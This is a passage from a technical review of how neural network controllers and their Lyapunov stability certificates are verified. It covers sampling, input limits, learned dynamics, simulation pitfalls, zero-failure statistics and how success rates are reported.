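Li and colleagues rule the error out by building u* into the controller. With N for the network and c for the largest allowed input, they use

u(x) = c · tanh(N(x) − N(x*) + tanh⁻¹(u*/c)).

At the target, the two network terms cancel, leaving u* regardless of the weights. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* also subtracts the network's value at the origin, and points out that a penalty in the training loss cannot make that value exactly zero. But subtraction alone makes the output zero there, so this construction repeats the vehicle's error unless the control input is defined as the deviation from u*.

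Trained networks rarely make the target an equilibrium by accident. *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (2020), which studies linear systems, requires the constant term of the controller to vanish near the equilibrium and notes that neural controllers in general do not satisfy this. Stating the requirement in a paper does not ensure that a controller meets it. In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, Zhou, Quartz and colleagues choose the constant term so that the target is an equilibrium and keep it fixed during training, but Cao and colleagues had to replace the method's path-following controller because the target was not an equilibrium. Anyone with the controller and the equations can test for the problem by computing the velocity at one state, the target.

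### Continuous proofs for controllers that act in steps

The system x′ = x + u with u = −30x has the closed loop x′ = −29x. With V = x²/2, V′ is −29x², so the proof is short and needs no excluded region.

A digital controller does not run this closed loop. It measures the state, computes an input and holds that input until the next measurement, an arrangement that engineers call a zero-order hold. If the measurement is x₀, the system obeys x′ = x − 30x₀ until the next one, and after h seconds the state is

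x(h) = (30 − 29eʰ)x₀.

With h = 0.1, the factor is −2.05. The input that was right at the start of the interval is far too strong by the end, so the state overshoots the target and ends about twice as far away on the other side. A state that starts 0.01 from the target is 13 away after one second. The loop converges only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires updating the input at least every 0.067 seconds.

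A discrete-time proof avoids this mistake if it uses the right map from one step to the next. *Sampled-Data Stabilization with Control Lyapunov Functions via Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programs* (Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues, 2021) explains that this map seldom has a closed formula for nonlinear systems, and uses the Euler approximation, which moves the state by h times its velocity at the start of the step. In the example, the Euler factor is 1 − 29h. At h = 0.068 this is −0.972, while the true factor is −1.041. A verifier using the Euler map correctly proves that V falls by 5.5 per cent at every step of that map, but in the actual loop V grows by 8 per cent per step. A simulation that takes the same Euler steps also shows V falling.

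The range of h in which the two disagree is narrow here, and for short steps the approximation does little harm. Taylor and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of systems, a controller designed in continuous time still works under a hold if the hold is short enough. The result is only "practical stability", meaning that for any distance R, however small, some hold time is short enough to bring the state to within about R of the target. Their definition guarantees that such a hold time exists but does not give its value. An appendix to *Regret Bounds for Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2020) derives explicit limits on the time between updates that keep a continuous-time Lyapunov function valid. One step shows that the state moves by at most a constant multiple of its distance from the target if the hold time is on the order of 1/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, so steep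 dynamics need frequent updates.

Other work accounts for the hold in the proof itself. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) covers neural controllers that update only when a rule based on the state triggers an update, and it combines V with extra functions that account for the time between updates. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) works in the other direction, from a condition checked in discrete steps to one in continuous time. If the state never moves faster than M, it moves at most MT during a step of length T. The paper uses this to bound the error and adds the bound to the inequality the certificate must satisfy.

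### Learned equations and their margin

When the equations of motion are unknown, a second network can learn them from data. The solver then proves that V decreases along trajectories of the learned model φ, but the controller will run on the real system f.

Zhou and colleagues work out how much margin this requires. Suppose every pair of state and input lies within δ of a sampled pair, and the model's error at the samples is at most α. Let K_f and K_φ be the Lipschitz constants of the real system and the model. Between a sample and a nearby point, the real velocity can change by K_f δ and the model's by K_φ δ, so the model's error is at most

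K_f δ + α + K_φ δ

everywhere. An error in the velocity changes V′ by at most M times as much, where M is the steepest slope of V. If V′ along the model is below −β everywhere, and β is larger than M times the model's error, V also falls in the real system.

Putting the paper's constants into this formula gives the following margins.

| System | K_f | K_φ | δ | α | M | Margin needed | β used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
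| Van der Pol oscillator | 3.46 | 5.20 | 0.0005 | 0.0085 | 1.249 | 0.016 | 0.02 |
| Path following | below 45 | 108 | 0.0001 | 0.007 | 4.43 | 0.099 | 0.1 |

The nine million evenly spaced samples for the oscillator cover a square of side 3, so they are 0.001 apart. A state in the middle of four samples is 0.0007 from the nearest, slightly more than the stated δ. This raises the required margin to 0.018, which is still below 0.02.

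The path-following result is harder to accept. The paper describes sampling states and inputs uniformly, so the samples must cover two state components and an input that ranges from −5 to 5. Covering that space with balls of radius 0.0001 takes at least 4.8 trillion samples, one for each ball. The minimum would be 64 million if the samples only had to cover the inputs that the trained controller gives. β leaves almost no room for a larger δ. The controller may still work well, since the formula allows for the worst case at every point, but the stated δ is probably too small to support the proof.

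As with a grid check, the margin means that a ball around the target has to be excluded. For the pendulum with V′ = −r², the condition V′ < −0.02 holds only at distances above 0.14 from upright. Inside the ball, Zhou and colleagues rely on a quadratic V for the linear approximation at the target. They assume that this approximation is known and that the quadratic V proves convergence from everywhere in the ball. They get this V from the linear design that training starts from. Training then changes the controller, so the convergence assumption needs to be checked again for the trained controller.

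Without a margin, model error can move the equilibrium. If the learned model of the cart misses a constant push of 0.3733, a controller that correctly outputs zero at the target leaves the cart at 0.3733/k₁, where the faulty controller left it. *Neural network based control of unknown nonlinear systems via contraction analysis* (2025) proves more generally that, with bounded model error, trajectories converge to a ball around an equilibrium whose position is unknown, and that the ball's radius is proportional to the error bound.

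*Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* (2023) computes the learned model's velocity at the target under the controller's input there, and subtracts it from the model. This guarantees that the target is an equilibrium of the model, but the target is an equilibrium of the real system only if the controller's input there holds the real system in place. Wei, Jiang and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Neural Lyapunov Control*, call the difference between the dynamics in training and in use the "reality gap" and train against an adversary to make the controller more robust to it.

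### Limits on the input

Every motor has a maximum torque, and a formula that omits this limit assumes more torque than the motor can deliver. Suppose the system x′ = x + u again has the controller u = −30x, this time without any hold, but the motor can deliver at most 1 in either direction. A proof that ignores this limit covers every starting state. With the limit, any x above 1/30 gets the full input of −1, so x′ = x − 1, which is positive once x exceeds 1. A trajectory that starts at 1.1 reaches 2 after 2.3 seconds and keeps growing. The true region of attraction is |x| < 1, and raising the gain above 30 would not enlarge it.

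Chang and colleagues' published pendulum controller shows how large the omission can be. For a rod of mass 0.15 and length 0.5, the controller is u = −23.1717θ − 6.7996ω, and Chang and colleagues report that the Lyapunov conditions hold at all states up to a distance of 6 from upright. At the edge of that domain, the controller can command a torque of 145, nearly 200 times the 0.74 needed to hold the rod horizontal. Li and colleagues test their own pendulum controllers with two motors, the stronger of which delivers only 8.15 times the torque that holds the rod horizontal. With Chang and colleagues' controller, that motor would reach its limit when a stationary pendulum is 15 degrees from upright. The pendulum might well recover from larger tilts, but the proof does not cover them, because it assumes a torque that the motor cannot supply.

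Wang and Fazlyab, Zhou and colleagues, and Li and colleagues avoid this gap by using tanh to keep the controller's output within the limit.

Wang and Fazlyab also compare their controllers with the linear-quadratic regulator, the standard linear design. They certify the linear controller only in a region where it stays within the limit. The result is sound, but it puts the linear design at a disadvantage, because a controller can keep working after its motor reaches the limit. They report regions two to four times larger than those of other methods, and part of that advantage may come from this restriction.

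### A sensor misread twice

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, found a correct proof of the wrong property for another kind of controller, the programmable logic controller (PLC). PLCs are industrial computers that read sensors and switch motors, conveyors and grippers on and off in short cycles called scans. In this benchmark, language models write the PLC programs, and a simulated plant responds to them. The programs have no Lyapunov functions, so where a workflow includes formal verification, the verifier checks logical properties instead.

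In one task, a gripper has to release a workpiece onto a receiver. A sensor signal named X22 turns on once the receiver has the workpiece. Agents4PLC, a workflow that generates both a program and the properties to check, produced a program that waits for X22 before it opens the gripper, as if the signal meant that the receiver was ready. The generated properties contained the same misreading. One of them allows the gripper to open only when X22 is on.

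The verifier correctly confirmed that the program had these properties. It used no model of the plant and let the sensor inputs take any value, so X22 could turn on at any time. In the plant, X22 turns on only after the gripper has opened. The program waited for X22 before opening the gripper, so the gripper stayed closed for all 1,600 scans under each of three test conditions. The program broke no safety rule, so checking only the safety rules would not have revealed the failure.

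Kim and colleagues present this as one mechanism, not as an estimate of how often it occurs. Of the 100 programs from this workflow, 11 passed all their property checks, and these succeeded in 37 of 40 simulated cases. The three failures match the three conditions of the gripper task. Verification timed out for most of the other programs, which had different tasks, so the high success rate does not show how much verification helped.

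The simulated plant is also a model, and Kim and colleagues have not compared it with measurements from physical equipment. It exposed this error because its sensor followed the task description. If the plant had been written with the same misreading of X22, the simulation would have agreed with the proof.

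## What trajectory simulation tests and what it misses

Simulation tests what the user of a controller cares about, which is whether the system reaches its target. The check has three steps:

1. Draw starting states at random from the region that the certificate claims.
2. Integrate the closed-loop equations numerically from each one.
3. Count a trajectory as converged if it comes within a set distance of the target before a time limit and stays there for a set period.

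A poor choice at any step can hide a failure, or produce one that the real closed loop does not have.

### Where the trajectories start

The simulations' starting states should cover the whole claimed region and nothing outside it. For the pendulum whose motor cuts out, a check that draws only from the ellipse V < 5/6 finds no failure, even if the paper claims the whole box. Starting states outside the claimed region can produce failures that don't contradict the certificate.

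Sampling the region evenly becomes harder with more state variables. The simplest method draws states from a box and discards those where V is above the claimed level. For the cartpole, the region that Li and colleagues found takes up less than 1 per cent of the training domain, so drawing from that domain would discard more than 99 per cent of the states. During training, they instead adjust random states to lower V, stopping once each state is inside the region, so many end up just inside the edge. That is a sensible place to look for failures, but the failure rate there may differ from the rate across the whole region.

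If the claim covers changing conditions, the simulation has to sample them too. *Neural-NPV Control* varies parameters such as wind during each simulated flight.

The starts should also be new, because researchers learn little by retesting a controller from the starts they used to select it. *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* (2026), which stabilises a pole on a cart, chose its controller settings with 20 development starts, froze the controller, and only then drew the 300 starts for the main test. Of these, 200 came from a large box and 100 from near the position where the pole hangs down.

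### Errors from the integration

The simplest way to integrate the equations is to take Euler steps, as in the earlier example of a digital controller. Take x′ = −30x, whose true solution shrinks by a factor of 20 every 0.1 seconds. With a step of h = 0.1, the next state is

x + 0.1 · (−30x) = −2x.

The simulated state doubles in size and switches sides of the target at every step. A start at 0.01 reaches 10.24 after one second, although the system is stable. With h = 0.05, each step multiplies the state by −0.5 and the simulation converges, as it does for any step shorter than 0.067.

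Li and colleagues warn that a large time step can make convergent trajectories look non-convergent. The remedy is to repeat every failed trajectory with smaller and smaller steps until the result no longer changes. If the failure disappears, the integration caused it. For the short simulations in their training loss, Li and colleagues use steps of about 0.001 seconds, partly because a half-trained controller can make the closed loop react very abruptly.

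The interval at which a digital controller updates its input is part of the closed loop and is separate from the integration step. If the controller holds its input for 0.1 seconds, the simulation must keep that interval at 0.1 seconds when it uses shorter integration steps. Otherwise, shortening the steps can hide a real failure.

Other integration methods can hide an instability. The backward Euler method uses the velocity at the end of each step instead of the beginning, and is a common choice for equations with very fast components. For the unstable system x′ = 30x with h = 0.1, the next state y must satisfy y = x + 3y, so y = −0.5x. The simulated state halves in magnitude at every step, while the true state grows about twentyfold.

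The same thing happens with less extreme numbers. An oscillation that turns at one radian per second and grows by 1 per cent per second grows to 2.7 times its initial size over 100 seconds, but a simulation using backward Euler steps of 0.05 seconds shows it shrinking to 22 per cent. For linear closed loops in continuous time, the backward method can make an unstable system look stable but never the reverse, while the ordinary Euler method can only make a stable system look unstable.

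*Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* uses an integrator that estimates its own error and shortens its steps when the error is too large, with a relative tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰. This is much safer than a fixed step, but rerunning a few trajectories with a different tolerance is still a worthwhile check and takes little compute.

### Deciding that a trajectory has converged

The distance tolerance and the time limit have to be chosen together. A tolerance of 0.01 detects the limit cycle of radius 0.05, which a tolerance of 0.1 misses. But a strict tolerance with a short time limit rejects controllers that converge slowly. For example, the system x′ = −x³ converges from every starting point. From x = 1 it follows x = 1/√(1 + 2t), so it is still at 0.18 after 15 seconds and needs about 5,000 seconds to reach 0.01. The test should therefore allow more time for a trajectory that is still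 approaching the target when time runs out. Requiring only that the state remain in the region would be worse, because the slow-growth system could then pass.

The holding period matters because a trajectory can pass close to a target and leave again. Suppose x₁′ = −x₁ and x₂′ = 0.5x₂. The target (0, 0) is unstable because any nonzero x₂ grows. Yet a trajectory that starts at (1, 0.001) comes within 0.05 of the target after 3 seconds, stays that close until 7.8 seconds, and then moves away and does not return. Both a check that stops at the first arrival and one that requires the state to stay for four seconds count this as a success.

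*Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* avoids this error by checking the end of the run. It simulates each trajectory for 45 seconds and counts it as settled only if every state variable stays within a fixed limit, such as 0.05 for the pole's angle, during the last two seconds. By then, x₂ in the example would have grown far beyond any such limit.

*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the hand-written rules that decide whether a simulated robot has completed a task, such as stacking blocks. A language model compared each task's instruction with the code of its rule and proposed situations in which the rule's result would contradict the instruction. A program then recreated these situations in the simulator and ran the original rule on them. The audit found 61 defects in 142 tasks from three benchmarks. In 40, the rule accepted an attempt that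 did not fulfil the instruction, and in 21 it rejected one that did.

In one task, a robot stacks three blocks with an overhang. The benchmark ends the attempt as soon as the conditions for success hold, so it records a success while the stack is toppling. Song and colleagues' repaired rules count a success only after the conditions have held for one second.

Only three of the 61 defects came from a verdict given too early. Ten came from tolerances that were too generous, 17 from missing conditions and 15 from requirements that weren't in the instruction. The other 16 came from rules that used a substitute for the physical state. One rule was based on the command to open the gripper, so a computer mouse counted as placed on a stand while the gripper still held it 21 cm above. A stability check based on a falling V instead of the state would make a similar mistake about convergence, because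 V also falls on the hill from the earlier example while the state moves away.

Song and colleagues then scored recorded attempts by published robot programs under both the old and the repaired rules. The verdict changed for up to 9.1 per cent of a program's attempts. In that case, every change was from failure to success, which raised the success rate from 30.0 to 39.1 per cent. The rankings stayed the same on all three benchmarks. These tasks involve no Lyapunov functions, so the percentages don't apply to stability checks, but the cause of the errors might. The benchmarks' developers could confirm that a rule accepted a scripted expert's successful attempt, but this reveals little about how the rule treats other attempts. A convergence rule likewise needs testing on closed loops whose behaviour is already known, including some that don't converge, such as the unstable example above.

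A simulation can use a proof instead of the distance and the holding period to judge convergence. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) simulates a two-wheeled balancing robot and stops each run when the trajectory enters a set from which an analytical proof guarantees convergence. For each of the three controllers tested, 58.48 per cent of the sampled starts entered the set within 20 seconds. *Implicit Predecessor-Based Region of Attraction Estimation and Robust Invariance Analysis* (2026) uses the same rule with a limit of 15 seconds.

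For the pendulum with the controller u = −2θ, a simulation could stop as soon as 1.5θ² + θω + ω² fell below 1.7, because every state that meets this condition lies within 1.6 of the origin, where the earlier proof holds. That proof must not come from the certificate under test, because an error in the certificate could then also make the simulation report success.

### The argument for a separate check

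One reason to simulate a controller that a verifier has already accepted is that the verifier checked a formula someone had to write. With alpha-beta-CROWN, the user supplies the dynamics, the controller and V as code, according to the 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues.

The formula given to the solver can differ from the claim in the paper. It may omit the target, the requirement that trajectories stay in the domain, or a motor's limit. Its equations may only approximate the system's, as in the drone problem described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). The solver can also return a wrong result because of a faulty bound or a tolerance.

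Simulation avoids most of these sources of error. It integrates the closed-loop dynamics without using the decrease condition or the verifier's bounds, and it covers the excluded ball. It uses V only to sample initial states when the claimed region is a sublevel set. If an accepted pair fails in simulation, and still fails with smaller time steps and a longer horizon, there is an error somewhere that the verifier could not report, because its result was that no violation exists.

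Recording V along a failed trajectory narrows down the cause of the failure. If V keeps falling and the trajectory leaves the domain, the claimed region is not invariant. If V falls until the trajectory enters the excluded ball, but the state then stays away from the target, the problem lies inside the ball. If V rises somewhere the verifier checked, the next step is to compute V′ at that state with the verifier's equations. A positive value means the verifier missed a violation or allowed it, and a negative value means its equations differ from the simulator's.

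### Three levels of checking

Agreement between the two checks is harder to interpret, as Li and colleagues' experiments show. They first simulate trajectories from random starting points in the claimed region, then run a gradient search, and then attempt a formal proof. Each test is stronger than the one before, and they depend more on the weaker tests as the number of state variables grows.

To find out which parts of their two-stage training mattered, they removed one part at a time on the cartpole and a six-dimensional quadrotor. The table gives the success rate under each test. The first stage normally trains on a mixture of states inside and outside the estimated region of attraction. For the last row, they replaced this mixture with random states.

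| Training | Cartpole, proof | Cartpole, gradient search | Cartpole, simulation | Quadrotor, gradient search | Quadrotor, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| First stage only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Second stage only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages, randomly drawn training states | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With only the first stage, someone who relied on simulation would have accepted a V that is not a Lyapunov function every time. However, simulation rejected everything that the two weaker training methods produced. No pair in the table passed the proof or the gradient search and then failed in simulation, so the table contains no false positives. Li and colleagues' controller gives the right input at the target by construction, and their conditions cover the edge of the domain, which removes two common causes of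 false positives.

On the twelve-dimensional drone, more than a million simulated trajectories also converged, although gradient search could still find violations. These results are compatible because V can rise briefly along a trajectory that still reaches the target, and some violations may lie in regions that few trajectories enter.

Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026), in *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*, found the same pattern after changing the closed loop. They trained controllers that turn or move a rigid body to a chosen position, and estimated a region of attraction for each with a neural V. Then they simulated actuators mounted 5 to 40 degrees off the correct angle. In 21 of 32 cases, the Lyapunov conditions failed at some sampled states in the original region, but every sampled start in that region still converged. Tariq and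 colleagues recomputed the regions anyway, because without the conditions they knew only that the simulated starts converged.

### When the verifier is sound

A sound verifier makes simulation redundant if the formula contains every premise of the theorem and its equations describe the real system. Every trajectory that starts in the region must then converge, so a failed simulation can only reveal a fault in the simulator. The proofs that Cao and colleagues checked in Lean come close to meeting these conditions, since they include the target and do not depend on numerical precision.

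Most neural certificates do not prove convergence to the target, if only because they exclude a region around it. Li and colleagues describe formal verification as implying their other two tests, but their theorem proves only that trajectories enter the excluded set. For the pendulum with the strong motor, that set has the same area as a disc of radius 0.34. A simulation that requires the state to come within 0.05 of the target therefore tests something that the proof does not establish.

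Trusting a verifier's proof also means assuming that a large program is implemented correctly. SoundnessBench's planted counterexamples exposed false proofs by three established verifiers. Simulation would not necessarily catch such errors in a stability problem, because trajectories can still converge when the Lyapunov conditions are violated. It would catch the errors that matter to the controller's user, those that keep trajectories from converging, provided they affect enough starting states.

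### What zero failures supports

Finitely many runs can prove that a convergence claim is false, since one real failure is enough, but they cannot prove that every start converges. For all 39 controllers that Tariq and colleagues evaluated without actuator errors, every start they sampled in their test region converged. For one of these controllers, however, the test region contains a second rest state, and a closed loop that starts exactly there never moves.

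Finding no failures in simulation limits how common failures can be. If a share p of all starts fail, the chance that N independent starts all converge is (1 − p)ᴺ. This is below 5 per cent when p is above about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Zero failures in N runs therefore supports a failure share below about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence, which is 1 per cent for 300 runs and three in a million for a million runs. For 99 per cent confidence, the limit rises to 4.6/N. Medical researchers use the same calculation when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a version that works for any confidence level.

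The limit applies only to the distribution the starts were drawn from. In twelve dimensions, most of a region's volume lies near its edge. If the region were a ball, only about 244 in a million uniformly drawn starts (one in 4,096) would fall within half its radius. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, so the limit for starts within half the radius is 3/244, or 1.2 per cent, rather than three in a million. Trajectories that start farther out also pass through this inner region and give some further evidence about it. But if a drone spends most of its time near its target, a separate sample from there would be worth the small amount of extra computation.

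*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions about any report of zero side effects: how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they followed for how long. Both questions also apply to simulation. If the convergence rule accepts a small limit cycle, a million runs without a failure are evidence that failures under that rule are rare, but not that the trajectories converge to the target.

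Simulation still cannot practically rule out small failing regions. Lowering the limit to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ of the domain, the size of the six-dimensional box in the discussion of sampling, would take about 10¹¹ runs. But simulation can easily find a tiny violation if many trajectories run into it. In the system with the narrow bump, 46 per cent of starts end at the bump, so ten random starts would miss the failure only about once in 500 tries. A search for violations of the decrease condition has to find the bump itself, whereas a simulation can start elsewhere and follow a trajectory to it.

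### Estimating the worst violation

*SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, March 2026) uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to estimate the highest value of V′ anywhere in the region, including at states that no search has visited.

1. Start many searches at random states between a small inner level of V and the claimed level. Each search climbs V′, with random noise at every step that helps it escape from minor peaks.
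2. Divide the final values of V′ into blocks and keep the highest value in each block.
3. Fit the generalised extreme value distribution to these maxima. It has a location μ, a scale σ and a shape ξ. If ξ is negative, the distribution ends at μ − σ/ξ, which estimates the true maximum of V′.
4. Refit the distribution to many random resamples of the maxima to get an upper confidence limit for that end point. Accept the region if the limit is negative and the distribution fits the data well enough.

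For example, if μ = −0.5, σ = 0.1 and ξ = −0.25, the estimated maximum is −0.1, so V would fall everywhere in the checked region. If ξ is −0.15 instead, the estimated maximum is 0.17, and the method rejects the region even if every value it found was negative. Ordinary gradient search would pass the pair in both cases, because it only reports violations it has found.

The method assumes that the searches ran long enough to visit states in the proportions the theory requires, and that the maximum is an isolated peak. No test of the collected values can confirm that the searches covered the region. If they all miss a narrow bump in V′, the fitted distribution describes only the rest of V′, and the method can accept a bad pair. Zanotta and colleagues therefore call the result a "conditional statistical certificate". The region below the inner level needs a separate proof. Because the method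 uses V and the equations of motion, it cannot detect a wrong equation, and neither can a verifier.

On the Van der Pol oscillator, sum-of-squares programming certified 95 per cent of the true region of attraction. Given the same polynomial V, SCORE certified 83 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. With a simpler V that Zanotta and colleagues trained, it certified 37 per cent.

SCORE also accepted a system with 500 state variables within ten minutes, at a nominal confidence level of 99.99 per cent. The other methods in the comparison handled at most 20 variables in that time. However, the test system was linear, so a computer could have determined its stability from the eigenvalues in about a second. The result shows that the calculation is feasible at this size, but because the test system was stable, it does not show how often SCORE would accept an unstable one.

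The confidence level also warrants caution in high dimensions, because the verdict can depend on a very small ξ that is difficult to estimate from data. For an ordinary rounded peak, the paper's theory gives ξ = −2/n with n state variables. With 500 variables, ξ is −0.004, which puts the estimated maximum 250σ above μ. If the fit gave −0.008 instead, the distance would be only 125σ.

### When the simulator shares the verifier's model

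A simulator that uses the verifier's equations also repeats any errors in them. This third objection is the hardest to answer because most papers test their controllers on the same model that they used for training and proof. Such a simulation can still expose a faulty solver, a failure inside an excluded ball or a region that trajectories leave, but it cannot expose an error in the equations, such as a missing motor limit.

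Simulation results can depend heavily on the model used. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on balancing a pendulum on a cart, describes a controller trained on a linear model and simulated from 80,979 starting states. The controller stabilised about 33 per cent of these states on the linear model, but only 20 per cent on a model of the laboratory equipment. A controller trained on the laboratory model stabilised 57 per cent there. Testing only on the linear model would not have revealed the drop in performance or the better alternative.

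A programmer can make the simulation partly independent of the verification with little work, by writing the simulator from the original equations of motion instead of importing the code that went to the verifier. If that code has a wrong sign, the two programs will give different velocities at the same state, and comparing them at a few random states will probably reveal the error before anyone runs a trajectory.

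A more detailed simulator gives a stronger test. Tariq and colleagues estimated their regions assuming that the body carries out each commanded movement exactly. They then ran two of the controllers in the MuJoCo physics simulator on models of a small satellite and an underwater vehicle, where a second controller has to produce the commanded movements. None of 200 runs on either vehicle left the estimated region. When they put the underwater vehicle's actuators 40 degrees out of line, one run left the region computed for correctly mounted actuators, but no run left the recomputed region. By the 3/N rule, 200 runs without an exit support an exit rate below 1.5 per cent. The runs included no disturbances, and the simulated vehicles matched their models exactly, so that figure does not apply to a real vehicle in moving water.

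## Counting simulated failures in the success rate

Papers on controller synthesis usually summarize a method's reliability as a success rate. Because training starts from random weights and samples, researchers run the method several times and report the share of runs that succeeded. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026), for example, defines the success rate as the percentage of training runs that end in a valid certificate. Papers on stability mostly use a similar definition, in which a run succeeds if the verifier accepts the result. If a simulation later shows that an accepted controller misses its target, the run normally still counts as a success.

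### What counts as a success

Wu and colleagues count a run as a success if the verifier accepts the pair before time runs out. For the pendulum and for a vehicle that tracks a circular path, the limit was 10 minutes, or 16 minutes for Zhou and colleagues' slower method. Each method had 10 runs. The last column gives the average certified area, counting failed runs as zero.

| System | Method | Checked region | Success rate | Average area |
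|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, no torque limit | Chang and colleagues | radius 6 | 100% | 11 |
| Pendulum, torque up to 6 | Chang and colleagues | radius 6 | 20% | 13 |
| Pendulum, torque up to 6 | Zhou and colleagues | radius 4 | 30% | 1 |
| Pendulum, torque up to 6 | Wu and colleagues | box, ±12 | 100% | 61 |
| Path tracking | Chang and colleagues | radius 1 | 100% | 0.5 |
| Path tracking | Chang and colleagues | radius 1.5 | 80% | 1.4 |
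| Path tracking | Zhou and colleagues | radius 0.8 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Path tracking | Wu and colleagues | box, ±3 | 100% | 8 to 9 |

The success rate of Chang and colleagues' method ranges from 20 to 100 per cent here, depending on the torque limit and the size of the checked region. In Lu and colleagues' tests, it was 54.7 per cent on the pendulum and zero on the vehicle, whose paths were about ten times as tightly curved.

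The choice of verifier matters as much. When Wu and colleagues replaced their own verifier with dReal, the pendulum stayed at 100 per cent. Path tracking fell from 100 to 60 per cent for controllers that started from a linear design, and from 100 to 0 for those that started from reinforcement learning. Every run in the second group used the full ten minutes, so the zero means that dReal accepted nothing in that time. It doesn't mean that the controllers fail. (dReal also supplied the counterexamples during training, so the trained pairs may have differed too.)

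A faster computer can raise the success rate when runs have a time limit. Edwards and colleagues limit the number of training rounds instead. A run succeeds if the verifier accepts within 25 rounds, or within 100 for properties that need two functions. Over ten runs per problem, their success rates range from 50 to 100 per cent. On one region-of-attraction problem all ten runs succeeded, but the fastest took 1.2 seconds and the slowest 288, so a one-minute limit would have given a lower rate.

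*Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) describes the software built on this framework. The software stops after ten rounds by default, so a user who keeps that setting may see fewer successes than the published tables show. It must also exclude a small ball around the target when dReal checks a Lyapunov function, but not when it uses Z3, which handles polynomials. Two problems in the same table can therefore succeed under different conditions.

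Li and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate for all 11 of their test cases, with asterisks marking those where a proof could not be obtained. They compare their method with Yang and colleagues' and with a 2024 method by Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, using five runs each. A dash means no figure is available.

| System | State variables | Yang and colleagues | Shi, Hsieh and Zhang | Li and colleagues | Strongest check behind the last figure |
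|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 80% | 80% | 100% | proof |
| Double integrator | 2 | 60% | 60% | 100% | proof |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 100% | 80% | 100% | proof |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 60% | 40% | 100% | proof |
| Path tracking, wide steering limit | 2 | 100% | 60% | 100% | proof |
| Path tracking, narrow steering limit | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | proof |
| Cartpole | 4 | – | 20% | 100% | proof |
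| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | – | 80% | 100% | gradient search |
| Flat quadrotor | 6 | 100% | 80% | 100% | gradient search |
| Ducted fan | 6 | – | – | 100% | gradient search |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | – | – | 100% | simulation |

The 100 per cent success rates for the cartpole and the full quadrotor are not comparable, because the first rests on a proof and the second on simulated trajectories. Five runs are also very few, since a method that succeeds only 55 per cent of the time has a one in 20 chance of succeeding in all five.

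These success rates don't measure the size of the certified region. On the cartpole, Wu and colleagues' method also has a 100 per cent success rate, but its certified regions have an average volume of 0.021. The one successful run of Shi, Hsieh and Zhang's method certified a region with a volume of 0.93, and Li and colleagues' runs averaged 306.

### Subtracting the failures

Let N be the number of training runs, A the number of pairs that the verifier accepted, and F the number of accepted pairs that fail in simulation. The usual success rate is A/N. The corrected rate is

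(A − F)/N.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher trains 50 pairs, the verifier accepts 40, and the researcher then simulates all 50 controllers from many starting states.

| Hypothetical runs | All trajectories converge | At least one fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Rejected | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 41 | 9 | 50 |

The uncorrected rate is 40/50, or 80 per cent, and the corrected rate is 34/50, or 68 per cent. The six failures stay in the denominator because they were training runs in which the method did not work. Excluding them would give 34/44, or 77 per cent, which would hide most of the 12-point drop. With only 50 runs, the corrected rate is consistent with true rates from about 54 to 79 per cent.

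A single confirmed failure moves a pair into F if it contradicts the paper's claim. A trajectory that circles the target at a distance of 0.05 does not contradict a claim that trajectories come within 0.1. But a reader may need the system to reach the target itself, so a paper that excludes a ball around the target should report separately how many pairs miss the ball and how many reach it but miss the target.

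The correction can change which method looks better. Suppose a verifier accepts the controller–certificate pairs from 90 per cent of one method's runs, and 30 per cent of those pairs are false positives. The corrected success rate is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent. A second method with 70 per cent accepted and no false positives then has the higher rate, although its rate was 20 percentage points lower before the correction. The ranking reverses when more than about 22 per cent of the first method's accepted pairs are false positives.

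A lenient verifier could produce such a gap by itself. A larger excluded ball or a looser tolerance can only add acceptances, so lenient checking can raise the uncorrected success rate.

Averages that include failed runs need the same correction. In Wu and colleagues' pendulum test with limited torque, Chang and colleagues' method has an average area of 13 over ten runs, only two of which succeeded. The larger of those two runs has an area of 66. If that run were a false positive, the average would fall to about 6.

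Computing F also requires running the verifier on pairs that fail in simulation. Li and colleagues simulate first, so they never run the verifier on a pair that misses its target. This saves a lot of computing time, and their figures therefore need no correction for failures that their simulations can detect. However, their results can't show how often the verifier would have accepted a bad pair.

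### Why the corrected rate is still an upper limit

The simulation misses some false positives, so they are still counted as successes. If a share p of starting states leads to failure, M independent trajectories include at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ.

| Share of starts that fail | 10 trajectories | 100 trajectories | 500 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
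| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
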